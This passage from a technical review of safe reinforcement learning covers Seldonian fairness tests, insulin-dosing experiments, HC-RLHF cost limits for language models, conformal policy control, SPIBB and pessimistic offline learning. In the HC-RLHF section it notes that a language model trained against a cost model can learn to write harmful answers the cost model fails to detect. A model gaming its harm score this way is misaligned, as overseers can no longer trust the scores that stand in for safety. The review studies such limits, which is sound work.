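| Demographic parity | Share of students predicted to score above 3.0 |
| Disparate impact | The same share, with the lower figure usually at least 80 percent of the higher |
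| Equal opportunity | Share of high scorers wrongly predicted to score low |
| Predictive equality | Share of low scorers wrongly predicted to score high |
| Equalized odds | Both of these error rates |

Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials with various amounts of data. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers reliably enforced all five definitions, and they did so without a significant loss of accuracy. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two existing methods designed for fairness, each behaved unfairly under at least one definition. Those methods always returned a classifier, while the Seldonian ones could return No Solution Found when data were scarce, which counts as fair. An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), did not include these tests, only the grade predictions and the insulin experiment.

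Some definitions of fairness conflict. In the résumé example, a user might want both the average predictions and the average errors to be similar for the two groups. But the gap in predictions minus the gap in errors always equals the true difference in aptitude, which is 2, so both gaps can't be small. A Seldonian algorithm given both constraints should return No Solution Found with high probability. It would return the same answer if it had too little data, so the user would have to work out which problem to fix.

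### Adjusting insulin doses

The third experiment concerned type 1 diabetes. People with it inject insulin before meals to avoid high blood sugar, but too much insulin causes low blood sugar, or hypoglycaemia, which can lead to confusion, coma or death. A policy here is a formula for the dose before each meal. Thomas and colleagues simulated human metabolism in detail and treated each day as one trajectory. The objective rewarded blood sugar close to the ideal level. The constraint was that a new policy must not increase a measure of low blood sugar that gave extra weight to dangerous episodes.

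The comparison algorithm estimated every policy's performance with importance sampling and returned the policy with the best estimate. Its reward included a penalty for low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, it often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it improved the initial policy with one to five months of data.

If the true failure rate were above 1.5 percent, 200 trials without a failure would be unlikely. However, trials in which the algorithm kept the initial policy also count as successes, and it often kept that policy when it had little data. The comparison algorithm had a penalty but no statistical test, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of a separate harm constraint. A penalised method with a high-confidence test on its total reward would have been a closer comparison.

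The main text calls the insulin algorithm Seldonian, but the supplement calls it quasi-Seldonian. It needed an approximate bound because five months provide only about 150 trajectories. With that many, Hoeffding's margin would be 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, even without importance weights. An approximate bound is riskier here than in the grade predictions because the samples are small and severe episodes are rare, as in the earlier example of rare disasters. Thomas and colleagues say neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

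More broadly, the paper states that the framework doesn't address harm the user never considered. The insulin constraint, for example, covers only low blood sugar. Long-term high insulin levels are also harmful, as the paper notes, but a policy that raised them could still pass the test. The user would have to think of that harm and either add a constraint or include it in the objective.

### Limiting a language model's harm score

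HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, brings the framework to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains to write answers that score well. In HC-RLHF, people make two separate comparisons, one of helpfulness and one of harm. The harm comparisons train a cost model C, which gives an answer y to a prompt x a score C(x, y) such that

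$$\Pr(y_1\ \text{is judged more harmful than}\ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2))}} .$$

If one answer's cost score is 2 points higher than another's, there is an 88 percent chance that a person would judge it more harmful. The harm measure g is the model's average cost score over all prompts minus a threshold τ.

The method splits the prompts into a training set and a test set. During training, it maximises the reward score while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average cost below τ. The estimate adds four times the t-test margin for a training batch and twice the margin for the final safety test. This pessimism makes the trained model more likely to pass the safety test. For the same reason, the 2019 regression algorithm doubled the predicted margin in its search.

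The safety test has the finished model answer the held-out prompts, scores the answers with the cost model and computes an upper bound on the average cost. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.02 standard deviations above the sample average. The test needs no importance weights, which are the main difficulty with long trajectories, because the answers come from the model being tested and nobody has to act on them.

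The experiments compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that also limits the average cost but has no confidence margin or safety test. They used three small language models, Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B (3 billion each). Both methods used the same reward and cost models, and according to those models, HC-RLHF produced fewer harmful answers. When both methods gave safe answers, HC-RLHF's had the higher reward score 70 percent of the time with LLaMA3.2-3B and 92 percent with Qwen2.5-3B.

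A separate language model, GPT-4o mini, also compared the methods' answers to 100 test prompts. The table gives the number of prompts where GPT-4o mini preferred each method's answer.

| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF preferred | Tie | Safe RLHF preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
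| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The results favour HC-RLHF throughout, but the evidence is stronger for helpfulness than for harmlessness. If the two methods were equally harmless, a gap as large as 46 to 29 would occur about one time in 15.

To check the guarantee, the researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 data points, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. None of the resulting models exceeded the threshold on a large held-out data set. Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5 percent, just below the 10 percent that δ allows. But every candidate also passed its safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting a bad model, and the results are better evidence that pessimistic training worked than that the test did.

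Another experiment varied the threshold for LLaMA3.2-3B, with 72,000 training samples and 4,000 for the safety test. Safe RLHF met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Each threshold had only one run, too few to estimate a failure rate.

### What the language model bound covers

The HC-RLHF theorem limits the average score from the cost model, not the harm people would suffer or perceive. True average harm equals the average score plus the cost model's average error, and δ does not account for that error. If the cost model gives low scores to confident but dangerous medical advice, testing on more prompts makes the estimate of the average score more precise but does not correct those scores.

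Testing on held-out prompts doesn't solve this, because the same cost model scores the answers in both training and testing. A language model trained to lower its cost score can learn to write answers whose harm the cost model doesn't detect, and such answers would also score well on new prompts. The paper describes this effect for reward models, where scores can keep rising while the answers get worse.

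The human comparisons determine only the differences between cost scores. Adding 5 to every score would therefore leave all the predicted comparisons unchanged, but it would raise an average cost of −3 to 2 and turn a pass at the threshold τ = 0 into a failure. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms that raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so nothing in the cost model's training ties a score of zero to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

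Averaging also lets low costs cancel high ones. Nine answers with a cost of −10 and one with a cost of 80 average −1, which is below a threshold of zero. A user could instead limit the share of harmful answers and ask people to judge the answers in the safety test. With 4,000 judgements and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's margin is 1.7 percentage points, so if people judged 1 percent of the answers harmful, the upper bound would be 2.7 percent. This bound would cover harm as those people judged it, for prompts like the ones in the test. Each candidate would need 4,000 human judgements.

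### Regulating an untested policy

A safety test gives a yes-or-no answer about one candidate. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead adjust how far an untested policy may depart from one already known to be safe. Their method starts with a baseline policy π_b whose average harm is at most α, the level the user will tolerate, and an optimised policy π_opt that may be too harmful. It combines them into

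$$\pi_\beta(a|x)\ \propto\ \min\big(\pi_{\text{opt}}(a|x),\ \beta\,\pi_b(a|x)\big),$$

where x is the situation, a is now an action and β controls how much change to allow. The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a clinic gives 30 percent of its patients a high dose and the rest a standard dose, while the optimised policy would give 90 percent the high dose. At β = 1, the formula gives 0.3 for the high dose and 0.1 for the standard dose. Dividing each by their sum of 0.4 means 75 percent of patients get the high dose. Raising β to 3 gives the optimised policy, and lowering it to 1/7 gives the clinic's baseline policy.

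To choose β, the method reweights records collected under the baseline. Let w_i be the importance weight of record i under π_β, ℓ_i its observed harm and B the largest possible harm. The method starts with a small β and increases it for as long as

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\ell_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}\ \le\ \alpha .$$

The terms with w_max, the largest possible weight, account for the next patient under worst-case assumptions. The search stops at the first failure because harm may not rise steadily with β, and a later value could pass by luck.

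In the clinic, suppose side effects follow 5 percent of standard doses and 15 percent of high doses. The baseline causes them in 8 percent of patients and the optimised policy in 14 percent. If the clinic tolerates side effects in 12 percent of patients, it could give the high dose to 70 percent. With 100 typical records, the method would allow the high dose for 54 percent of patients, and with 1,000 it would allow it for 68 percent. Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 adds 12 percentage points to any rate estimated from 100 patients. A high-confidence test using that margin would reject every change and couldn't confirm that even the baseline meets the limit.

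Conformal policy control can move this quickly because its guarantee is about an average. Prinster and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb E[\text{harm}]\ \le\ \alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where the expectation covers the random draw of records as well as future situations and actions. The term ε measures how sensitive the choice of β is to a single record. It limits the expected relative change in β when one record replaces another. In the clinic, an ε of 0.05 would raise the guaranteed limit from 12 to 16.4 percent. The theorem also assumes exact weights, whereas the practical algorithm approximates the mixture of past policies and estimates w_max from samples.

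A guarantee on average harm and a high-probability guarantee do not imply each other. Leaving ε aside, suppose the clinic's limit α is 5 percent, and half of all possible data sets lead to a policy with 1 percent harm and the other half to one with 9 percent. The average is 5 percent, so the first guarantee holds, but the clinic gets a policy above its limit half the time. A high-probability guarantee at δ = 0.05 would forbid this. However, it would allow policies that harm every patient for 5 percent of data sets and 5 percent of patients for the rest, which averages almost 10 percent.

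An average guarantee limits how often large overshoots can happen. If average harm is at most α, the chance that the chosen policy's harm reaches k times α is at most 1/k. A user relying on this bound alone would have to set α to 0.25 percent to be 95 percent confident that harm stays below 5 percent. A company that repeats the procedure across many products may care mainly about the average, while a hospital that adopts one policy for years has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee.

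One experiment compared the two kinds of guarantee directly, using a related method that removes doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. The harm measure was the share of remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits of the data, the method held this share at or below every target. It also kept more of the true claims than Learn Then Test, an existing method that had to remove more claims because it guarantees meeting the target with high probability.

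Conformal policy control was tested on choosing training data and on designing sequences. In the sequence task, a small language model proposed strings of 32 symbols, and a synthetic function that imitates molecule design scored them. Without control, over 80 percent of the proposals soon broke the function's rules and were useless. With the tolerance α above 0.6, the method kept violations within the limit and found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled model, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. Such a high tolerance makes sense when a failure wastes only one evaluation.

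## What should a learner do where the data are thin?

Conformal policy control uses the same number, β, in every situation to limit how far the new policy may move from the baseline. But a clinic may have records of thousands of patients with mild symptoms and only six with a rare complication. It could safely change its treatment of the first group and keep its current treatment for the second. With safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method of Laroche and colleagues, the learner decides whether to depart from the baseline separately for every state and action.

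### Copying the baseline where visits are few

SPIBB has four steps:

1. Count N(s, a), the number of times the data contain action a in state s.
2. List every pair (s, a) whose count is below a threshold N_∧. These are the rare pairs.
3. Build a model of the environment from the data. The estimated probability of reaching s′ after taking a in s is the share of recorded visits to (s, a) that led to s′, and the estimated reward is the average of the recorded ones.
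4. Find the policy with the highest expected return in that model, among policies that give every rare pair exactly the baseline's probability.

The last step is ordinary policy iteration with one restriction. In each state, the policy keeps the baseline's probabilities for the rare actions and gives all the remaining probability to the well-tried action with the highest estimated value. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not the resampling method behind the BCa bound.

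Laroche and colleagues work through a state with four actions, two of them rare:

| Action | Visits | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Many | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Many | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Few | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Without the restriction, the new policy would always take action 4, whose high estimate comes from a few visits. SPIBB keeps the probability of action 4 at 0.2 and moves the 0.4 from action 2 to action 3. If the estimates are right, the expected value in this state rises from 2.6 to 3.0.

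The relaxed version may lower a rare action's probability but never raise it. Here it also takes the 0.1 away from action 1, which brings the estimated value to 3.2. The guarantee covers only the strict version. Suppose the few recorded tries of action 1 were unlucky and its true value is 10. The baseline is then worth 3.5, strict SPIBB 3.9 and the relaxed version only 3.2. Strict SPIBB avoids this loss because it always takes action 1 exactly as often as the baseline does.

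### The theorem

Let Ĵ be expected return in the estimated model, V_max the largest absolute return possible, and |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions. Returns here are not multiplied by 1 − γ. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's performance is at least J(π_b) − ζ, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\big[\hat J(\pi_{\text{new}})-\hat J(\pi_b)\big].$$

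The first part is an error term that allows for mistakes in the model. The part in brackets is the improvement the model predicts. If the predicted improvement is larger than the error term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real gain.

The proof treats the rare actions as part of the environment. After a well-tried action, the new policy follows the baseline's choices among rare actions until it next has a free choice, so Laroche and colleagues bundle each well-tried action with the baseline behaviour that follows it. Because the baseline produced the data, the data include at least N_∧ records of each bundle and how it ends. A concentration inequality then keeps the error in each bundle's estimated outcome below ε, the square root in the formula. These errors can build up over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a policy's return in the model is within 2εV_max/(1 − γ) of its true return.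 Comparing two policies doubles this bound, which gives the 4 in the formula.

In Laroche and colleagues' bounds, δ has the same meaning as in the other guarantees, because the inequality in the proof concerns the random draw of the data. They nevertheless describe the bounds as Bayesian, in keeping with the criterion they started from.

### The threshold the theorem demands

Take a small problem with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1 and δ = 0.05. The logarithm is 25.6 and the factor in front of the root is 80. An error term of 0.1 therefore requires

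$$80\sqrt{\frac{51.2}{N_\wedge}}=0.1,\qquad N_\wedge\approx 32.8\ \text{million visits}.$$

The requirement applies only to state-action pairs where the policy would change, but the policy can change in a state only if at least two actions there have been tried often enough. Meeting the requirement for all 100 pairs would take 3.3 billion recorded decisions, even if the visits were spread evenly.

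Laroche and colleagues mostly used thresholds between 5 and 100 in their experiments. At a threshold of 10, the error term is 181. If returns lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1, so the theorem rules out no possible loss. The error term doesn't fall to 1 until the threshold reaches about 328,000. They suspect that the true error term is half as large, which would reduce 32.8 million to 8.2 million, but they haven't proved it.

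The formula requires so much data partly because it assumes that every error in the model biases the comparison in the same direction at every step. The term 2^|S| raises the requirement further because it accounts for every possible set of next states, even though an action in a small maze can lead to only a few squares.

Later researchers have treated this gap as normal. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the amount of data the guarantee needs "substantial" and says users usually pick the threshold and δ, then calculate the tolerance ζ. With a threshold of 10, ζ is larger than any loss the policy could suffer, so the evidence for safety at such settings has to come from experiments.

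### The gridworld and random environments

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a five-by-five board, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each move went in the chosen direction 75 percent of the time, in the opposite direction 5 percent and to each side 10 percent. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. With γ = 0.95, the baseline policy scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6, which roughly correspond to reaching the goal in 18 moves and 10 moves.

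For each setting, they generated 100,000 data sets, trained a policy on each one and measured its true return. They report the mean return over all runs and over the worst 1 percent. The second average covers 1,000 policies, so it describes rare failures on this board well.

Ordinary learning, which takes the best policy in the estimated model without restriction, beat the baseline on average. But its worst 1 percent of runs were far below the baseline, sometimes even with very large data sets, and its mean performance did not rise steadily with more data. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large data set may contain them only once or twice, and a single lucky outcome then looks certain. More data can make performance worse at first because the learner gave actions absent from the data the lowest possible value, so an action could look good only after it appeared in the data.

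Relaxed SPIBB tied for the best mean performance, and the worst 1 percent of its runs stayed above the baseline. Strict SPIBB did slightly worse on both measures, and with low thresholds it was slightly unsafe on data sets of ten trajectories. With a threshold of 20, both variants were safe and came close to the best policy on large data sets.

The relaxed version does well despite having no guarantee because a sensible baseline seldom takes bad actions. The rare actions are therefore mostly bad, and dropping them usually helps. When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a random policy, the relaxed version lost this advantage and strict SPIBB did slightly better. On these data, both versions were unsafe in some cases with at most 20 trajectories and thresholds of 10 or below.

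The comparison also included the held-out safety test of Thomas and colleagues, with a t-test. This method was nearly safe, but its policies performed well below the best one. δ = 0.9 gave the best compromise, but it requires only 10 percent confidence, so here too the observed safety came without a useful guarantee.

A second set of experiments used randomly generated environments and baselines of varying quality. When the baseline was poor, ordinary learning was safe and did better than SPIBB, which was too cautious with small data sets. When the baseline had already closed 90 percent of the gap between a random policy and the best one, only the SPIBB versions counted as safe in the worst 1 percent of runs. Laroche and colleagues say that losing half the remaining gap, or 5 percent of the whole, would still be good performance, and that they expect such losses from their theorem. But at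 the threshold of 10 used in these experiments, the theorem allows a loss of any size.

These experiments give good evidence that a small threshold prevents most disasters in small environments like these. A hospital can't repeat them, because it has one data set and no way to measure the true return of a policy it hasn't used. It would have to take a threshold from a simulator. It could then run a safety test on SPIBB's policy using held-out data, because the test's guarantee doesn't depend on the threshold.

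### Replacing visit counts in a neural network

In a continuous environment, the same state almost never occurs twice, so ordinary counts are useless. Laroche and colleagues replaced them with pseudo-counts in a simulated helicopter task. The state has two position and two velocity coordinates, and the nine actions are combinations of thrust. To compute an action's pseudo-count in the current state, they measured the distance d from that state to each state where the action was recorded. Each recorded use adds 1 − d, or nothing if d is 1 or more, so ten uses at a distance of 0.5 count as five visits.

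They built the rule into DQN, a standard method that trains a neural network to predict the value of each action. For each recorded transition, the training target is

$$r+\gamma\Big[\sum_{a'\ \text{rare}}\pi_b(a'|s')\,Q(s',a')+\Big(\sum_{a'\ \text{not rare}}\pi_b(a'|s')\Big)\max_{a'\ \text{not rare}}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Ordinary DQN's target uses the highest predicted value among all actions at s′. The modified target weights the values of rarely seen actions by the baseline's probabilities and maximises only over the rest, so an overrated rare action can't dominate the estimate.

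With data sets of 10,000 to 30,000 transitions, ordinary DQN did significantly worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10 percent of runs got the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline's mean at every threshold of 1 or more, and its worst 10 percent also beat the baseline's once the threshold reached 8. SPIBB-DQN helped less when Laroche and colleagues reduced the noise in the helicopter's movement, which made the baseline harder to beat.

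The evidence about rare failures is much thinner than it was on the board. The 300 runs came from only 20 data sets, each used for 15 rounds of training. Even if none of the 20 had led to a bad policy, the result would be compatible with failures on up to 14 percent of data sets. The pseudo-count also depends on how distance is defined. The helicopter's map is one unit wide, so a flight recorded half a map away still counts as half a visit. That was reasonable for a task with smooth physics and no obstacles, but near a cliff the same rule would count safe flights as evidence about dangerous ones.

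### Comparing two policies in the same possible environment

SPIBB grew out of *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, the 2016 paper that compares the new policy with the baseline within each possible model of the environment. Let Ξ be the set of models ξ that remain plausible given the data. The method looks for

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \big[J(\pi,\xi)-J(\pi_b,\xi)\big].$$

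The more common approach compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. The paper shows that this can reject a better policy, using an example in which both policies pass through the same uncertain state. In one possible environment, the new policy earns 11 and the baseline earns 10. In the other, they earn −9 and −10. The new policy is better by 1 in both, but the test rejects it because it compares −9 with 10.

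Sometimes only a randomised policy can guarantee a gain. Suppose there are two possible environments. One action beats the baseline by 1 in the first and ties with it in the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action is certain to improve on the baseline, but choosing between them with a fair coin gains ½ on average in either environment.

The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. The paper's approximate algorithm assumes that the model is exactly right about the baseline's own actions. Under that assumption, the baseline earns the same return in every possible environment, which leaves a standard problem that can be solved efficiently. In a simulation of customers using a website, this algorithm improved substantially on the baseline when data were scarce, while ordinary learning sometimes did much worse than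 the baseline.

Laroche and colleagues object that assuming no error in the baseline's actions can remove all the caution. If the baseline takes every action at least occasionally, as it did in their tests, this means assuming no error anywhere, which amounts to ordinary learning. SPIBB does not try to find the best policy for this criterion. It searches only among policies that differ from the baseline only where data are plentiful, which makes it about as fast as ordinary learning.

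### An error budget instead of a threshold

With a threshold of 10, SPIBB may change nothing about an action with nine visits and anything about an action with ten. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this cut-off with a budget. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a|s)-\pi_b(a|s)\big|\ \le\ \epsilon,$$

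where e(s, a) is a bound on the model's error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s, a). Changing the probability of an action with 100 visits uses up the budget ten times as fast as changing that of an action with 10,000. The practical algorithm takes probability from the action with the lowest estimated value and gives it to the one that offers the most improvement per unit of budget, until the budget runs out or only the best action is left. In tests on a gridworld and a navigation task, Nadjahi and colleagues found that this soft version outperformed SPIBB.

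Their safety proof for the full algorithm assumes that the expected error bound at the next state and action is at most κ times the bound at the present one, for some κ below 1/γ. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that this assumption fails in very simple environments. Suppose the data contain 100 visits to a state with one action, which leads to either of two final states with equal probability. Each final state then has about 50 visits, so its error bound is about 1.41 times (√2) as large, but at γ = 0.95 the assumption requires a ratio below 1.05. Data thin out wherever paths branch, so the problem is widespread. On the random environments from the earlier tests, Scholl and colleagues found no combination of baseline and data set that met the assumption at any discount factor above 0.6. By then, at least two other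 papers had repeated the claim that the soft algorithms were provably safe.

Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by also requiring that, in every state, the new policy look at least as good as the baseline when the user scores each action by the average return that followed it in the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is then at most εG_max/(1 − γ), where G_max is the largest absolute return. Nadjahi and colleagues had proved a similar result using values calculated from the estimated model, but Scholl and colleagues know of no way to apply Hoeffding's inequality to those values. The inequality applies to simple averages of recorded returns if the returns for each state-action pair are independent, but overlapping returns from one trajectory are not independent.

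For the 25-state problem with G_max = 1, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires ε = 0.005. Moving all the probability from one action to another then takes about 2.7 million visits to each action. Moving a tenth of it takes about 27,000, because the error can be ten times as large when the change is one tenth as large. This reduction is the advantage of a budget, although 27,000 visits per action is still a lot for such a small problem.

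As with SPIBB, the settings that worked best in experiments were far from the ones the theorem requires. When Scholl and colleagues tuned the algorithms for performance alone, they chose δ = 1 and ε = 2 for the repaired version on the random environments. With these settings the theorem guarantees nothing, because its bound on the loss is 40 times the largest possible return and holds with probability at least zero. A version without a guarantee, which counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget, performed best of the whole SPIBB family. Scholl and colleagues also tested the provably safe algorithms with settings that made the bounds meaningful and concluded that they need "huge amounts of data".

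### Tighter bounds and known structure

A 2023 paper by Wienhöft and others attacked the gap from the side of the mathematics. It rewrites the environment so that every action leads to at most two next states, adding intermediate states where necessary. The model then consists of many separate coin-flip probabilities, and the term 2^|S| disappears. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, restate the resulting limit on the threshold as

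$$N_\wedge\ \le\ \frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta},$$

with ζ standing for the error term. (They print ζ without the square, apparently by mistake, since the square follows from the form of the error term.) In the 25-state problem, the requirement falls from 32.8 million to 18.3 million visits per pair. A sharper version, which uses the exact distribution for estimating a coin's bias, brings it to about 13 million. At a threshold of 10, the error term is about 73 instead of 181, which is still useless.

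Engelen and colleagues get more from each record by using what the user already knows about the environment. The user marks which actions share the same unknown probabilities, and the method pools the visits to all of them. On an icy board, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. If we ignore the walls on Laroche and colleagues' board, a user who knew that every move slips in the same way could count all moves together. The theorem would then require about 13 million moves in total instead of 13 million for each state-action pair.

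Engelen and colleagues also remove some actions before looking at any data. If an action's best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst possible outcome, no optimal policy takes the first action, whatever the unknown probabilities are. They report that the combined techniques reduce the data needed by several orders of magnitude across five test environments.

Even with pooling, the bound is too loose to guarantee an improvement from data sets of ordinary size. The largest ones on Laroche and colleagues' board had 10,000 trajectories, or perhaps 200,000 moves. Pooling all of those moves would still leave an error term of about 0.8, four times the largest improvement available. The assumed structure also has to be right. If one corner of the board is icier than the rest, the pooled estimate will be wrong there but will look reliable because the count is high.

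Outside knowledge had already helped in the 2016 work on baseline regret, in an experiment with a battery used to buy and sell electricity. The physics of charging is well understood, so the authors estimated only how prices move between 10 levels, instead of the outcomes of 1,000 state-action pairs. Their approximate algorithm gave the best results in most cases, though the results were averaged over only five runs.

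### Several rewards at once

Multi-objective SPIBB, a 2021 extension, treats several rewards separately and requires the new policy to match the baseline on each, up to a tolerance. Copying the baseline on rare pairs works well with several rewards because the list of rare pairs doesn't depend on the reward. In the four-action example, SPIBB would copy the baseline on actions 1 and 4 whether the user was measuring recovery or side effects. Choosing among the well-tried actions needs a further condition, since action 3 could have a higher value than action 2 but also more side effects.

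Cho and colleagues pursue the same aim without counts. For each candidate policy, their method estimates performance on one goal and a lower bound on the change in each protected measure. It returns the policy with the highest estimated performance among those whose lower bounds are all above zero, or the baseline if there are none. The method works with any set of candidate policies and needs no table of states, but it can only replace the baseline everywhere or not at all.

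### Pessimism in large state spaces

Scholl and colleagues distinguish methods like SPIBB, which restrict the policies a search may return, from methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions. Lowering the estimates is the idea behind pessimistic offline learning, where "offline" means that the learner can't collect new data. One simple form changes the rewards in the estimated model to

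$$\tilde R(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)-\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}.$$

The penalty subtracted from an action's reward is five times as large after four visits as after 100. The learner then finds the best policy for the adjusted rewards, which doesn't require knowing the baseline policy.

A short argument shows why pessimism can protect against loss. Let u(π) be a margin of error for the estimated return of π, and suppose that with probability 1 − δ all these margins hold together. If π̂ is the policy with the highest value of Ĵ(π) − u(π), then

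$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat J(\hat\pi)-u(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi_b)-u(\pi_b)\ \ge\ J(\pi_b)-2u(\pi_b).$$

The new policy can be worse than the baseline by at most twice the uncertainty about the baseline. The baseline is usually the policy the data describe best, because it produced them. If the margin of error for the baseline is 0.04, the new policy can be at most 0.08 worse, however uncertain the estimates for the other policies are.

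The argument needs margins that are both valid and small, which were hard to achieve in the experiments. For Laroche and colleagues' board, the theory requires a penalty coefficient κ of roughly 100, but the value that worked was 0.003. At 0.004 the learner avoided the goal because the data there were too sparse, and at 0.002 it behaved as if there were no penalty. At 0.003 its mean performance matched relaxed SPIBB's, but its worst 1 percent of runs fell below the baseline on small data sets. The same setting was unsafe in many of the random environments, and in the helicopter task no value they tried brought the learner close to the baseline.

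Another pessimistic method, which maximises return in the worst plausible environment, learned to stay in the middle of the board, where data were plentiful and the reward was zero. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because with so few data the margin for the baseline was enormous. The method's safety test, which is meant to catch such policies, rejected every policy the method produced in these experiments.

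In a large state space, something else has to take the place of N(s, a). If the value is a weighted sum of features φ(s, a), the margin for a single estimate is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\varphi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\varphi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda=\lambda I+\sum_i\varphi(s_i,a_i)\,\varphi(s_i,a_i)^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the recorded decisions and λ is a small constant. If every pair has a feature of its own, this is 1/√(N(s, a) + λ), which is the count-based penalty again. With shared features, records of one action also reduce the uncertainty about others. Suppose a drug's effect is proportional to its dose, and 100 patients have received one unit. The formula then gives an untried dose of two units the same margin as 25 real visits would. If two units are toxic, those 25 visits are fictitious, and the penalty is far too small where it matters most.

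A more general approach keeps every value function that fits the data about equally well and scores each policy by the lowest value any of them gives it. Where data are plentiful, the functions give similar values, so the score is close to the estimate. Where data are thin, their values can differ widely, so a large difference replaces a low count as the sign of too little data. Searching every neural network that fits a data set is infeasible, so a common substitute is to train several and penalise actions on which their values differ. But networks with the same design and data can make the same mistake, and their agreement about an untried action is then no evidence that it is safe.

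## What happens to the guarantee when policies are replaced repeatedly?

SPIBB and the held-out safety test each use one data set to make one decision. Most users would want to repeat the process, because a better policy produces more useful data. Its trajectories contain more of the situations that a still better policy would meet, so the importance weights stay smaller. On Mountain Car, with 200 trajectories and either the t-test or the bootstrap, Thomas and colleagues reached an average return of about 0.6 with a single update. When they updated after every 50 trajectories, the average was between 0.7 and 0.86. However, each replacement also adds a chance of adopting a bad policy.

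### Daedalus

Thomas and colleagues call their repeated algorithm Daedalus, after the father in Greek myth who told Icarus to be careful. It keeps a list of accepted policies, which at first contains only the initial policy. Each round has three steps:

1. Collect a fixed number of trajectories with whichever policy on the list has the highest estimated return. Add a fifth of them to the search set and the rest to the test set.
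2. Find one candidate with the search set and test it on the test set, as in the batch algorithm.
3. If the candidate passes and its estimated return beats every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test set. Otherwise, keep the test set for the next round.

After adopting a policy, the algorithm empties the test set to keep the next test valid. The old test data have indirectly influenced the next candidate, because they helped decide which policy collects the trajectories that the candidate depends on. After a failed test, the same policies stay on the list, so the test data have not affected the next search and the algorithm can keep them.

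In any one round, the chance of adopting a policy below the threshold is at most δ, so over k rounds the chance of adopting at least one is at most kδ. The 2015 paper printed this bound as 2δ, which would mean that the risk stops growing after the second round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected it to kδ, the figure his dissertation already gave. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100 percent after 20 rounds and gives no guarantee from then on. If the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one such adoption would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)^k, which passes 50 percent at round 14 for the same δ. Thomas leaves open whether this tighter bound holds for Daedalus, because the rounds share search data.

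The bound on the number of bad adoptions remains useful for longer. After 100 rounds, the expected number is still at most five. Daedalus can also recover from a bad adoption, because it chooses from the whole list of policies every round and may return to an older one once new data show that the current one is bad.

In practice, errors were much rarer than kδ allows. The Mountain Car error rate of under 0.6 percent came from runs of about 18 rounds, for which kδ is 90 percent. The threshold stayed at the initial policy's estimated performance, so it became easier to exceed as the policies improved.

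### Reusing the test data

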